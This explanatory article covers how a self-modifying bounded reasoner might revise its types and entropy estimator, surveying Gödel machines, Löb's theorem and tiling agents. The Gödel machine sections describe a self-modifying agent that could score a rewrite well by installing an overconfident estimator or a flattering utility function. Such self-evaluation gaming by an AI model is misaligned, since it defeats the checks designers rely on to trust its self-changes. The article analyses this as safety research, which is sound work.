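# How a bounded reasoner could revise its own type system and entropy estimator

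## What does it mean for a reasoner to revise its own types and its estimate of entropy?

A bounded reasoner is an agent that must form beliefs and choose actions with limited time and memory. Some can also self-modify, meaning that they change their own code, language, beliefs or decision rule. The version of the agent that exists after such a change is its successor. An agent's particular beliefs depend on its type system, the rules that determine which expressions it may form and which inferences about them it accepts. Its entropy estimator is the procedure by which it judges, from data and limited computation, how many bits of uncertainty remain. Most of the difficulty arises because an agent that revises either of these also changes how it would judge the revision.

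In the textbook account of rational belief, which leaves out limits on computation, an ideal Bayesian reasoner gives a probability to every possible state of the world and adjusts all of them whenever evidence arrives. The number of possible causal structures grows exponentially with the number of variables, as Davis notes in *Rational representations of uncertainty*, and ten variables allow about four billion billion causal diagrams without loops. For many common inference problems, no tractable approximation reaches even a fixed degree of accuracy in general. A bounded reasoner therefore has to weigh the accuracy of an answer against the computation it requires.

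*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she reasons about, so she is smaller than that world and cannot store even one complete and accurate hypothesis about it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can alter her own parts. Unlike Alexei, she has to work out how to be sure that her alterations help and leave her goals unchanged.

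### Types and the logic that comes with them

Suppose a sensor reports 22. An agent can treat that reading as a number, an even number or a temperature, and the choice determines what it may do with the reading.

Giving 22 the type "number" lets the agent add it to other numbers and compare it with them. The type of even numbers is narrower. Programming-language researchers call it a refinement type, meaning an existing type plus a condition that every member must meet. *Refinement Types* (2020), a tutorial, defines the non-negative integers this way, as the integers v for which 0 ≤ v. *The Design and Implementation of Typed Scheme* (2011), on a typed version of the programming language Scheme, uses a yes-or-no test as the condition, so the function that checks whether a number is even also defines the type of even numbers. Once the agent knows that a reading has this type, it can halve the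 reading without checking that the result is a whole number.

The number attached to a physical quantity changes in a specific, predictable way when the units change (*Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, 2023). For example, 22 degrees Celsius is also 71.6 degrees Fahrenheit. Whether a temperature is even is therefore a bad question, since the answer depends on the thermometer's scale. *Automated Reasoning for Physical Quantities, Units, and Measurements in Isabelle/HOL* (2023) describes a system in which users can compare only quantities of the same dimension. In that system, "22 degrees is more than 20 metres" is impossible to write rather than false.

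Types can represent propositions as well as categories. Haskell Curry noticed a correspondence between types and logic in 1934, and William Howard extended it in 1969. Under the Curry–Howard correspondence, a proposition is a type and a proof of it is a program of that type, so proving a proposition means constructing a member of its type.

| Proposition | Type | What a member of the type consists of |
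|---|---|---|
| A and B | pairs | a proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | tagged alternatives | a proof of A or a proof of B, marked to show which |
| A implies B | functions | a program that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| some n has property P | dependent pairs | a particular n and a proof that it has P |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionistic Type Theory* (2016) treats the proposition "m is even" as a type whose members are pairs of a number n and a proof that m = 2n. For the reading 22, the type contains a pair with n = 11, but for 23 the type is empty, so the proposition has no proof.

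If propositions are types, then changing the rules for forming types or programs can change what the reasoner is able to prove. Wadler's *Propositions as Types* recounts the classic case. In the 1930s Alonzo Church devised the lambda calculus, a minimal notation for functions, as part of a new system of logic. His students Stephen Kleene and J. B. Rosser found that the logic was inconsistent, which made it useless because every formula can be proved in an inconsistent logic. The inconsistency arose because a predicate could apply to itself. Church restored consistency by giving every term a type, which ruled out self-application. With this restriction, every program in the simply typed calculus halts, but some computable functions can no longer be written in it.

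An agent might well want those functions back. The usual way is to add an operator for general recursion, which takes any function from A to A and returns a member of A. This is convenient for programming, but it makes the logic inconsistent. The function that returns its input unchanged goes from A to A for every type A, so applying the operator to it yields a member of every type and hence a "proof" of every proposition, including false ones.

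Other additions strengthen the logic without making it inconsistent. Scheme's call/cc operator lets a program save its place and jump back there later. The operator's type matches Peirce's law, ((A → B) → A) → A, which is provable in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, a stricter system where a proof of "A or B" must show which of the two holds. An agent that reasons intuitionistically and adds call/cc for convenience also changes what it accepts as a proof.

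How closely types and logic are linked depends on the system. Paulson (2023) objects that the principle of propositions as types proved unworkable the first time anyone tried it, in the early proof checker AUTOMATH, and that all the main proof assistants now keep propositions and types apart. One reason is that if a program for log 3 must take a proof that 3 is positive as a second input, two different proofs might give two different logarithms, and the user has to show that they agree. Paulson objects to the principle in practice but calls it elegant and theoretically fruitful. An agent built like today's proof assistants could change some of its types without changing its logic. It could not assume this of every change, so "type system" here covers both the representation language and the logic.

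### Entropy and the need to estimate it

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to describe an outcome drawn from a known distribution. For a random variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), Claude Shannon's formula is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

An outcome with probability 1/2 has one bit of surprise, and an outcome with probability 1/1024 has ten. The entropy H is the average surprise, weighted by the probability of each outcome. A fair die has six outcomes with probability 1/6 each, so its entropy is log₂ 6, or about 2.585 bits. No code can communicate a long series of rolls in fewer than log₂ 6 bits per roll on average.

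Entropy is a property of a probability distribution, so it doesn't measure the complexity of a particular string. For that, mathematicians use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string on a fixed universal machine. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) writes it as K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, where U is the machine and |p| is the length of the program p in bits. Changing the machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. A string made of a million repetitions of "01" has very low complexity, but fewer than one in a thousand strings has a description even ten bits shorter than itself.

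No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to measure all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some limit, such as a billion bits. The second program would be only a little longer than the first, so with a high enough limit, it would be far shorter than the limit. It would then print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. A reasoner can still get an upper bound on K(x) by finding any program that prints x, since K(x) is no greater than that program's length.

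Entropy is easy to calculate when the distribution is known, but a reasoner seldom knows it. More data helps with that problem, but not with the other obstacle, computation. A pseudorandom generator is a short deterministic program that stretches a random seed into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from a truly random one. The numerical library JAX, for instance, produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. If such a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, it has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs, one for each seed, so the entropy of the output is at most 128 bits. The output's Kolmogorov complexity is also small, since the generator and the seed together print the string.

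The string looks like a million bits of noise to an observer who cannot find the seed. Trying every seed at a billion billion per second would take around ten trillion years. *Algorithmic Information Theory and Foundations of Probability* (2009) explains why compression software does no better. Gzip shrinks almost no truly random strings. If it regularly shrank the generator's output, it would be a fast test for telling that output from random strings, and the generator would not be pseudorandom.

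Cryptographers describe this gap with the terms "real entropy" and "pseudoentropy". In *Inaccessible Entropy I*, Haitner, Reingold and colleagues (2020) use "real entropy" to mean Shannon entropy. A variable has pseudoentropy of at least k if no efficient test can distinguish it from some variable whose real entropy is at least k. The generator's output has at most 128 bits of real entropy and a million bits of pseudoentropy.

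Finzi and colleagues define entropy relative to an observer with limited computing time. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T, they choose the one that minimises the program's length plus the average number of bits it needs to encode the data. That average is the time-bounded entropy. If a generator stretches a k-bit seed to n bits, the Shannon entropy of its output is k. For an observer limited to polynomial time, they prove that the time-bounded entropy of the same output lies between n − 2 − nε(k) and n + c. Here c is a constant and ε(k) is how much better than guessing the best fast test can tell the output from random bits, which vanishes quickly as the seed grows.

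The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it doesn't guarantee anything for a 128-bit seed. It also assumes that pseudorandom generators exist, which depends on the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though modern cryptography relies on them.

A bounded reasoner's estimate of the remaining uncertainty therefore depends on both the data and the reasoner. If the observer learns the seed, its uncertainty about the million bits drops to zero, even though the string is the same. An estimator can support a low estimate by producing a short code that achieves it on the data so far, but a high estimate may only mean that the estimator failed to find such a code.

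### An agent that predicts a sensor stream

Suppose an agent predicts the readings of a sensor that sends a whole number from 0 to 255 once a minute. The agent states its probabilities for the next number. It may edit its types, its entropy estimator, and its rule for approving edits.

At the start, the agent types each reading as a number from 0 to 255, and its estimator treats all 256 values as equally likely, which gives 8 bits per reading. Suppose the sensor produces only even values. If the agent changes the type to "even number from 0 to 254", 128 outcomes remain and the estimate falls to 7 bits. The agent could instead keep the old type and switch to an estimator that counts how often each value occurs. After enough readings, that estimator would also reach 7 bits, or fewer if some even values are more common than others.

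The two repairs handle an odd reading differently. The counting estimator, if it reserves a little probability for unseen values, assigns the reading a large surprisal and keeps working. Under the new type, the agent has no way to express the reading. But the type lets the agent prove things about every future reading that a table of frequencies could only show to be likely.

The choice of types also determines which outcomes count as distinct, and therefore which entropy is measured. Someone who records only whether a die roll is odd or even faces 1 bit of uncertainty per roll instead of 2.585. The die is as unpredictable as before, but the record omits the other 1.585 bits. The sensor agent could go further and type every message as "a reading". It would then predict the stream perfectly but know nothing about the temperature. A rule that approved any edit that lowered the estimated entropy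 would approve this one.

The agent also needs its entropy estimator to find out where its types fail. If someone switches the sensor from Celsius to Fahrenheit, readings near 22 jump to near 72 and the entropy estimate rises sharply, a sign that a better type is worth looking for. An agent that treats the readings as bare numbers can only relearn the stream from scratch, but one with a type for temperatures can attribute the jump to a change of units and convert its old forecasts.

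These signs can mislead. If the manufacturer adds a small pseudorandom jitter to each reading, some of the agent's uncertainty will persist. That uncertainty may come from physical noise, a pattern the agent's types cannot express, or a pattern they could express but the agent will never have time to find. The agent's entropy estimate is high in all three cases.

This is why it makes little sense to study the two revisions separately. Davis makes a similar argument about human cognition. How a mind represents uncertainty affects which algorithms can work on it efficiently, so Davis proposes optimising both together instead of fixing the representation and tuning only the algorithm. The sensor agent has a further complication, because the rule that would judge the joint result can also be edited.

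No complete design for such an agent exists, and the problem has no founding paper. The relevant ideas come from work done mostly for other purposes. The Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial, offers one candidate for the rule that approves revisions. Proof theory addresses whether a reasoner can trust its own logic or a successor's, algorithmic information theory addresses what an estimator can know, and machine learning suggests where new representations might come from. Demski and Garrabrant's survey of the obstacles to a theory of agents like Emmy lists several parts of the problem as open: how to combine logic with probability, how an agent can trust a much more intelligent successor, and what an agent should do when it discovers that its goal was stated in terms that do not fit the real world.

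## How does a Gödel machine decide to rewrite itself?

An agent that can edit its own types and estimator needs a rule for approving edits, and the strictest rule is to demand a proof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, proposed such a design in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report first released in September 2003. The report describes a program that may change any part of its own software, but only after proving that the change will serve its goal better than carrying on as before. Schmidhuber named it after Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves.

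### The initial program and its axioms

The machine runs on ordinary hardware in discrete time steps, from step 1 to its final step, T. Its memory at time t is a string of bits, the state s(t). Parts of this string hold the clock, the latest input, the latest output and the software, p. The initial software contains a problem solver, e, which interacts with the environment and can be any program, even a poor one. A proof searcher runs alongside it and looks for improvements to the whole of p, including the searcher itself.

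In the sensor agent, the problem solver is the part that issues forecasts, and it contains the agent's original type and estimator.

A utility function, u, defines the goal. Schmidhuber's standard example is expected future reward:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Env is the state of the environment, r(τ) is the reward at time τ, and E_μ is the expectation under a probability distribution μ. The designers don't have to give the machine μ itself, but they must give it a set M of distributions that contains μ. They could also choose another goal, such as the best worst-case performance. Suppose the sensor agent loses one point for each bit of code length, so it loses log₂(1/q) points if it gave probability q to the reading that arrives.

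The machine can prove things about u only from axioms, and p contains six groups of them:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. One might state that the pointer to the current instruction moves up by one unless there is a jump.
- Reward axioms fix the value of inputs and the cost of computation and actions.
- Environment axioms restrict how inputs may depend on earlier outputs, and they define the set M.
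- Uncertainty axioms supply ordinary arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings.
- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at step 1, including p.
- Utility axioms define u.

Schmidhuber argues that p can contain a full description of itself without any fundamental problem of circularity, because a program can include a routine that prints the whole program.

### How the searcher builds a proof

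The searcher runs proof techniques, which are programs that output proofs. It does this instead of going through all possible proofs in order of length because a short program can generate a long proof. A technique may read any part of the memory, but it can affect the current proof or trigger a rewrite only through six special instructions.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| get-axiom | adds an axiom to the proof |
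| apply-rule | applies an inference rule to two theorems in the proof and adds the result |
| delete-theorem | removes a theorem to free memory |
| set-switchprog | stores a candidate program, switchprog, that would carry out a rewrite |
| state2theorem | reads part of the memory and adds its contents as a theorem with a time label |
| check | tests whether the last theorem justifies running switchprog and, if so, runs it |

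None of these instructions can add an invalid step, so the machine does not have to verify a finished proof separately.

The state2theorem instruction lets the machine use observations in a proof. Once a sensor reading is in memory, the machine can accept as a theorem that the reading arrived, without deriving it from the state at step 1. Reading takes time, so the theorem describes a later step than the call. In Schmidhuber's example, a call at step 7,770,000 produces a theorem about step 7,775,555. Reading can also change the memory being read, so the instruction does nothing when asked to read memory that its own operation might alter.

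The searcher chooses which techniques to try using a version of universal search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973. Each technique w has a prior probability P(w), which is higher for shorter techniques. In phase i, the searcher runs every technique whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. If a technique w would produce the right proof in f steps, the searcher finds that proof within a constant multiple of f/P(w) steps.

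### The target theorem and one rewrite

The check instruction accepts only a theorem of this form:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 1), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = 0), Env(t₁)]

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that starts at 0. Only check can set it to 1, which leads to switchprog being run. The symbol ⊕ means the state stays the same except for the value in brackets. The left side is therefore the expected utility of running switchprog at time t₁, and the right side is the expected utility of leaving p alone and continuing to search. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking the theorem and acting on it takes time.

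Suppose one of the sensor agent's environment axioms is that the sensor sends each of the 128 even values with probability 1/128, independently of earlier readings, but its designers gave it the crude solver that spreads its forecast over all 256 values. With 1,000 readings left in its lifetime, the agent could rewrite itself as follows.

1. A proof technique writes a candidate switchprog. This program would change the type to "even number from 0 to 254", spread the forecast evenly over those 128 values, and delete the proof searcher.
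2. From the hardware and initial-state axioms, the technique proves that the present solver loses 8 points per reading.
3. It proves that the new solver would lose 7 points per reading, or 7,000 in all. The reward axioms put the cost of the rewrite at 0.1 points, so switching costs 7,000.1.
4. It proves a limit on how well the machine could do by waiting. The technique chooses a t₁ so close to the next reading that no other rewrite could take effect first, so a machine that waits will lose 8 points on that reading. It might find a better solver afterwards, but the source has 7 bits of entropy per reading, so no solver can lose fewer than 7 points on average. Waiting therefore costs at least 8 + 999 × 7 = 7,001 points in expectation.
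5. The target theorem follows, since a loss of 7,000.1 is better than a loss of 7,001. The check instruction confirms that there is still time before t₁, sets the switchbit, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to switchprog.

The machine can delete the searcher because there is nothing better to find in this environment. Schmidhuber allows that a machine may delete most of its software when the best policy is to repeat one simple action forever. Keeping the searcher would make the proof harder, because the machine would have to show that rewrites approved by the new version will do no harm. Löb's theorem is an obstacle to showing this, since it limits how far a consistent theory can prove that its own proofs are sound.

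The target theorem is harder to prove from a weaker axiom. If the agent knows only that every reading is even, the new type still saves exactly one bit per reading. But some even values may be much more common than others, and the searcher might soon find an estimator that exploits this. Step 4 then fails because the machine cannot prove that the rewrite beats waiting, even though it can be certain that the rewrite beats its present solver.

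### Why Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal

The searcher considers one switchprog at a time and runs the first that passes the test. This resembles hill climbing, where a series of small improvements can end at a local optimum. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is meant to rule this out. Under the theorem, if the utility function can be formalised and the axioms are consistent, running a switchprog that has passed the test has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative.

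The argument depends on the right side of the target theorem, which is the value of letting the present software run on, not of keeping the present solver forever. This software includes a searcher that may find and execute other switchprogs, so the comparison already covers every alternative the searcher would reach. If one of them were worth waiting for, the right side would be at least as large as the left, and the machine could not prove that the left is larger.

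Schmidhuber applies the same reasoning to the worry that an approved change might lead to destructive ones later. He writes that "all meta-levels are automatically collapsed into one" because the first change had to be worthwhile with all its later consequences counted.

The theorem guarantees a real improvement only if the axioms are true of the machine and its environment. Consistency is not enough, because consistent axioms can still be false, and from false axioms the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is beneficial.

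Even with true axioms, a rewrite is "globally optimal" only, as Schmidhuber puts it, "relative to the given resource limitations and initial proof search strategy." If a poor searcher would find nothing else for the rest of the machine's life, a rewrite that saves a tenth of a bit counts as globally optimal, even if a far better program exists that the searcher would never reach. Optimality also depends on the utility function that the designers supplied, which may not capture what they wanted.

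### What the machine may rewrite

Switchprog can rewrite any part of memory except a few that the hardware controls, such as the clock and the input cells. The machine may change how it divides time between solver and searcher, or make the solver run experiments to learn about its environment. It may speed up the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine with a 100-year life spends ten years building faster hardware because it has proved that the gain will outweigh the time spent.

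The machine can also change its utility function, but only if the change counts as an improvement under the current one. Schmidhuber gives this as the reason the machine would not install a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards. The switch is evaluated with the current function, under which the promised rewards have no value.

The machine can in principle edit its axioms as well. Schmidhuber's example is a machine that replaces or supplements its axioms with theorems it has derived from them. This can shorten later proofs, but it doesn't let the machine prove anything it couldn't already prove. To add an axiom that strengthened the logic, the machine would have to prove, using only the old axioms, that decisions based on the new one would earn more reward.

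Changes to the sensor agent's types and estimator depend heavily on what the environment axioms let the agent infer from data. The agent can use the state2theorem instruction to establish that the last thousand readings were even, but it can infer nothing about the next reading without an axiom that connects past readings to future ones.

Suppose the axioms give equal prior odds to two hypotheses: the sensor draws evenly from all 256 values, or evenly from the 128 even ones. After twenty even readings in a row, the second hypothesis is about a million times more likely than the first, and the chance that the next reading is odd is about one in two million.

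That small chance is enough to block the new type. Under the type "even number", an odd reading has probability zero, so its code length is infinite, which makes the expected loss infinite too. No finite run of even readings changes this. A switchprog could avoid the problem by including a fallback for excluded values.

A new estimator that keeps the old type but reserves a thousandth of its probability for odd values can do much better on the same evidence. It loses about 7.001 bits on an even reading and about 17 on an odd one. Since odd readings are so unlikely, it reduces the expected loss by almost a full bit per reading. The machine would still have to compare this edit with waiting, but both values are now finite.

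### What it costs to insist on proof

Any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some true statements unprovable. Even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must therefore miss some useful rewrites because it cannot prove that they are useful. A machine with limited resources must also miss those whose proofs it cannot find in time. Schmidhuber accepts both limits and notes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves a target theorem.

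Schmidhuber replies that humans could not do much either if no proof of a rewrite's value exists. This is not very convincing, since engineers adopt many improvements they have tested but never proved. His own earlier learning systems kept or undid changes according to measured reward.

Schmidhuber has a better reply to the objection from Rice's theorem, which says that no general procedure can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. The theorem concerns infinite classes of functions, whereas a Gödel machine faces a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. The machine also only has to determine which option has the higher utility, not calculate the exact utility of each. It may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief time needed to install the change. Such proofs work well for changes that leave the program's output the same. But the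 value of a new entropy estimator depends on future sensor readings, so a proof about the code alone cannot establish it.

The search for a proof can be extremely slow. The bound on search time contains the factor 1/P(w), where P(w) is the probability of proof technique w. This factor is constant for a given technique but may be enormous. In a language with 64 equally likely instructions, a particular technique of 20 instructions has probability 64⁻²⁰, so the factor is about 10³⁶. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite its searcher. It still has to find its first speed-up at the original speed. Marcus Hutter's related algorithm HSEARCH has a fixed proof searcher and cannot remove its constant slowdowns, which Schmidhuber says are typically far more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Schmidhuber leaves open which useful theorems designers should add as axioms so that the searcher doesn't have to prove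 them.

When critics objected that computers could not prove nontrivial theorems without human help, Schmidhuber pointed to the growing role of automated search in mathematics, as in the proof of the four colour theorem. The objection has lost much of its force now that AI systems are far better at proving theorems, though even a better prover has to start from axioms about the world.

Those axioms have to come from the designers. Schmidhuber replies that they need not be narrow. The set M could contain every computable distribution, or the designers could use his Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that are hard to compute. He adds that anyone who can state an assumption precisely enough for a scientific paper can formalise it. However, weaker assumptions support fewer theorems. The sensor agent could prove its rewrite in five steps only because it had an axiom that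 gave the exact distribution of the readings.

If an axiom is wrong, a Gödel machine's proofs can be wrong too. Suppose the axioms imply that every sensor reading is even, but the sensor sends 37. The state2theorem instruction adds the theorem that 37 arrived, which makes the system inconsistent. Every formula is then provable, including a target theorem for any switchprog, so the machine could approve an arbitrary rewrite.

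Schmidhuber notes that probabilistic axioms avoid some problems of this kind, because an observation does not contradict a prediction made with probability below 1. The axioms can still be inaccurate. If the true distribution lies outside M, more data will not add it to M, because the machine can change its axioms only through a proof that starts from them.

### Attempts to build one

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber wrote in *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (2011), eight years after the first report, that they knew of no full implementation. When they planned one, they found three difficulties in the original specification. Its utility function summed reward over clock time, which was awkward to program. Its target theorem referred to the switchbit but not to the program the bit would trigger. The specification also left unclear how the state encoded the environment, its probabilities,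 the machine's lifetime and the reward function.

Their solution uses a continuation, a data structure that represents the instructions a program has yet to execute. They write u_s̄(s, c) for the expected utility of running continuation c from state s, where s̄ is the state that makes the evaluation. The target theorem becomes

u_s̄(s, {wait until t; switchprog}) > u_s̄(s, {scheduler})

The scheduler alternates between the solver and the searcher, so the right side of the inequality is again the value of carrying on as before. The machine can search for proofs from axioms, or it can run both continuations on a copy of its state until it settles the inequality or runs out of time.

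The subscript s̄ matters because the utility and reward functions must come from the state that makes the evaluation. If they came from the state being evaluated, a rewrite could score well by installing a utility function that rates it highly. But Steunebrink and Schmidhuber take the environment model from the state being evaluated, because the model should change as the machine learns.

This creates a possible loophole for an agent that uses its entropy estimator as part of that model. Read literally, the formula uses the new estimator's probabilities to score what happens after the switch, so adopting an overconfident estimator could look more valuable than it is. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber guard against the corresponding problem for utility functions but do not discuss this one. A safer proof would use the old model to evaluate a replacement, and update that model only with new observations.

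They regard adding a proof searcher to an existing program as harmless, since before the first rewrite it only uses a fixed share of processing time. If that share is half, a computer twice as fast makes up for it. But they warn that a machine with a badly chosen utility function will tend towards a poor program. For example, a sensor agent whose goal was to minimise its estimated entropy could prove that it should type every message as "a reading". The same edit would fail if its designers scored it on forecasts of the original 256 values.

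*Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation*, a later chapter by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber (2012), describes how a program can inspect and change itself while it runs. One method is to have an interpreter run a copy of itself that shares its memory, so that the program can modify the functions that interpret it. Some layer must stay fixed, because software cannot change its processor's instruction set. The chapter therefore proposes a small interpreter with a few fixed, fast operations. Each basic step took about twenty nanoseconds on an average 2009 computer, which gave the program some fifty million chances per second to pause and examine itself.

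In an October 2013 interview (Muehlhauser 2013, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*), Steunebrink said that the technical problem of letting the system inspect itself at any time "can be considered solved". He was still working on how to encode the rules by which the system executes instructions inside a program that the system itself runs, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. Another difficulty was that automated reasoning tools are usually designed for objects that do not change, whereas a Gödel machine reasons about running code that includes its own prover.

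Steunebrink also warned that a bad self-modification may be irreversible. He doubted that anyone could start such a machine and wait for it to become intelligent. He expected its builders would have to test and correct it as it grew, much as people do with children.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can obtain and use its own source code. The paper constructs a program that simulates itself inside a virtual machine, then uses this to build programs that modify themselves. It proves that these self-modifying programs are equivalent to a Gödel machine in the rewrites they make, so Schmidhuber's optimality guarantee carries over, together with its conditions. The paper also proves that whether a change is an improvement is undecidable in general, even for a program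 with complete access to its own code.

Zhang and colleagues propose an "introspection threshold", by analogy with John von Neumann's idea that machines below a certain complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above the threshold, a system could simulate its own workings well enough to keep improving without outside help. This remains a hypothesis, and they have no single measure of complexity for locating the threshold. They find no evidence that current language models have the complete self-access that their formal construction requires. They also observe that practical self-improving systems drop Schmidhuber's requirement of proof and evaluate changes by statistical estimates or benchmark scores.

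## Can a reasoner trust a successor whose logic is as strong as its own?

In the Gödel machine example, the sensor agent deleted its proof searcher, so it never had to judge a successor that would go on approving edits. An agent that expects to keep learning will want to keep the searcher, and must then approve a successor that will act on proofs nobody has found yet. It cannot justify this by proving that whatever the successor proves will be true, because a consistent theory cannot prove that about itself.

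### Löb's theorem

Let T be a theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Numbers can encode proofs, so some sentences of arithmetic are in effect about what T proves. □P stands for the sentence "T proves P". Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The sentence □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves this sentence only when it also proves P.

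The derivation uses three facts about provability. If T proves A, T proves □A, because T can reproduce the checking of the proof. T also proves both □(A → B) → (□A → □B) and □A → □□A.

1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. Construct a sentence S that T proves equivalent to □S → P. Roughly, S reads "if T proves this sentence, then P". Gödel's method for building self-referring sentences provides it.
3. T proves S → (□S → P), so by the first two facts it proves □S → (□□S → □P).
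4. T also proves □S → □□S, so it proves □S → □P.
5. Together with the assumption in step 1, this gives □S → P.
6. That is equivalent to S, so T proves S.
7. T therefore proves □S.
8. From steps 5 and 7, T proves P.

If P is "0 = 1", then □P → P means that T is consistent. If T proved this, it would also prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

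### How the theorem blocks a rewrite

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with two parts. A suggester proposes an action, together with a proof in T that the action is at least as good as a fixed fallback. A verifier checks the proof, and if the check fails, the agent takes the fallback. Nobody has to trust the suggester, because a suggestion without a valid proof has no effect.

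Suppose the sensor agent works this way and falls back on the uniform forecast over all 256 values. It considers a successor of the same design that will use proofs in a theory T′ to look for better forecasts next week. The agent would like to argue as follows.

1. The successor's code guarantees that it will issue either the fallback forecast or a forecast f for which it has a proof in T′ that f is at least as good.
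2. If it issues the fallback, the agent has lost nothing.
3. If it issues f, then f really is at least as good, because what T′ proves is true.
4. Either way, the successor does at least as well as the fallback.

Step 3 requires T to prove, for every forecast f, that if T′ proves f is at least as good as the fallback, then it is. If T′ is the same theory as T, Löb's theorem implies that T must already prove that every forecast is at least as good as the fallback, which is an even spread. That includes a forecast that puts all its probability on a reading of 37. If T's theorems are true, T cannot prove this, so step 3 fails. The agent therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself.

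If the agent already has a proof in T that f is better, it can accept the conclusion without this trouble. It could also try to predict every decision its successor will make, but a bounded reasoner usually cannot, and if it could, it would have little need for the successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, therefore looked for agents that can approve a successor from general facts about how it decides, without predicting what it will decide. They called this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, and called the agents "tiling" agents because each approves a successor much like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The difficulty in step 3 is the Löbian obstacle, which is that a consistent theory cannot prove the general soundness of a theory as strong as itself.

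The obstacle also affects Gödel machines, and Fallenstein and Soares add a stranger difficulty. A Gödel machine cannot rule out that its own theory is inconsistent. If the theory were inconsistent, a machine that waited could later "prove" that any rewrite is good, and might by luck install the best one possible. So the machine cannot prove that a given rewrite is strictly better than waiting. The sensor agent avoided this problem earlier only because it knew that no program, even one installed by luck, could lose fewer than 7 bits per reading on average.

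### Successors that grow weaker

A theory can prove that a weaker theory is sound. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory, and let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms saying that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can complete step 3 for a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, but after seven rewrites the agent uses T₀ and cannot justify another rewrite in the same way. All these theories are consistent if set theory is consistent with the existence of an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set.

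Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory. An agent could get around the limit of seven by starting from T with the index 10¹⁰⁰, which takes little space to write and allows more rewrites than any machine could carry out. A worse problem is that the agent must step down a level even when it wants to change nothing. In their model, leaving the code alone counts as a rewrite into an identical agent, which the agent cannot trust. It also cannot trust a colleague at its own level, and each step down loses theorems that the previous version could prove.

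### The button that nobody presses

The designers could instead give T an axiom that whatever T proves is true, but by Löb's theorem this would make T inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares use a simple example to show that the problem does not depend on the details of formal logic.

In the procrastination paradox, an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or leave the same choice to its next version, which runs the same code. It reasons that the next version will either press the button or find a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It trusts that version's proofs, so it concludes that the button will get pressed either way and does nothing. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed.

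An agent that uses ordinary set theory presses the button at once. It presses by default unless it can prove that waiting is as good, and that proof would need the trust that Löb's theorem rules out. The obstacle therefore prevents endless delay here, and any way around it must prevent endless delay too. The chain of weaker theories does this. An agent that starts at T₇ may delay pressing for seven steps, but at T₀ it cannot prove that another delay is harmless, so it presses.

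In the discussion of *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, one reader traced the mistake to a missing base case: each version relies on the next to press the button, so no version has to press it itself. A finite lifetime would supply a base case, and so might discounting, which makes a press worth less the later it comes, and almost nothing in the very distant future. Another reader found it hard to take the paradox seriously because it requires an endless future, where many ways of reasoning fail. The reply was that designers can easily build an agent that presses the button, but such an agent lacks the trust in its successors that they also wanted.

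### Trusting a theory about some things

Several constructions get around the obstacle by limiting the claims on which the agent trusts its successor. Herreshoff's waterfall is an infinite series of theories, each of which trusts the next. It allows any number of rewrites, but an agent that uses it never presses the button. An agent that uses a modified version, the consistency waterfall, does press it, according to *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of open problems from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work took place.

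Fallenstein found another infinite series in which every theory proves only true statements. In this series, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is correct about any statement that a finite calculation would refute if it were false. "The forecasts never leave the range 0 to 255" is such a statement, because a single forecast outside the range would refute it. The guarantee does not cover "Someone will eventually press the button", because no finite wait would refute it, so the agent cannot use this guarantee to justify delaying.

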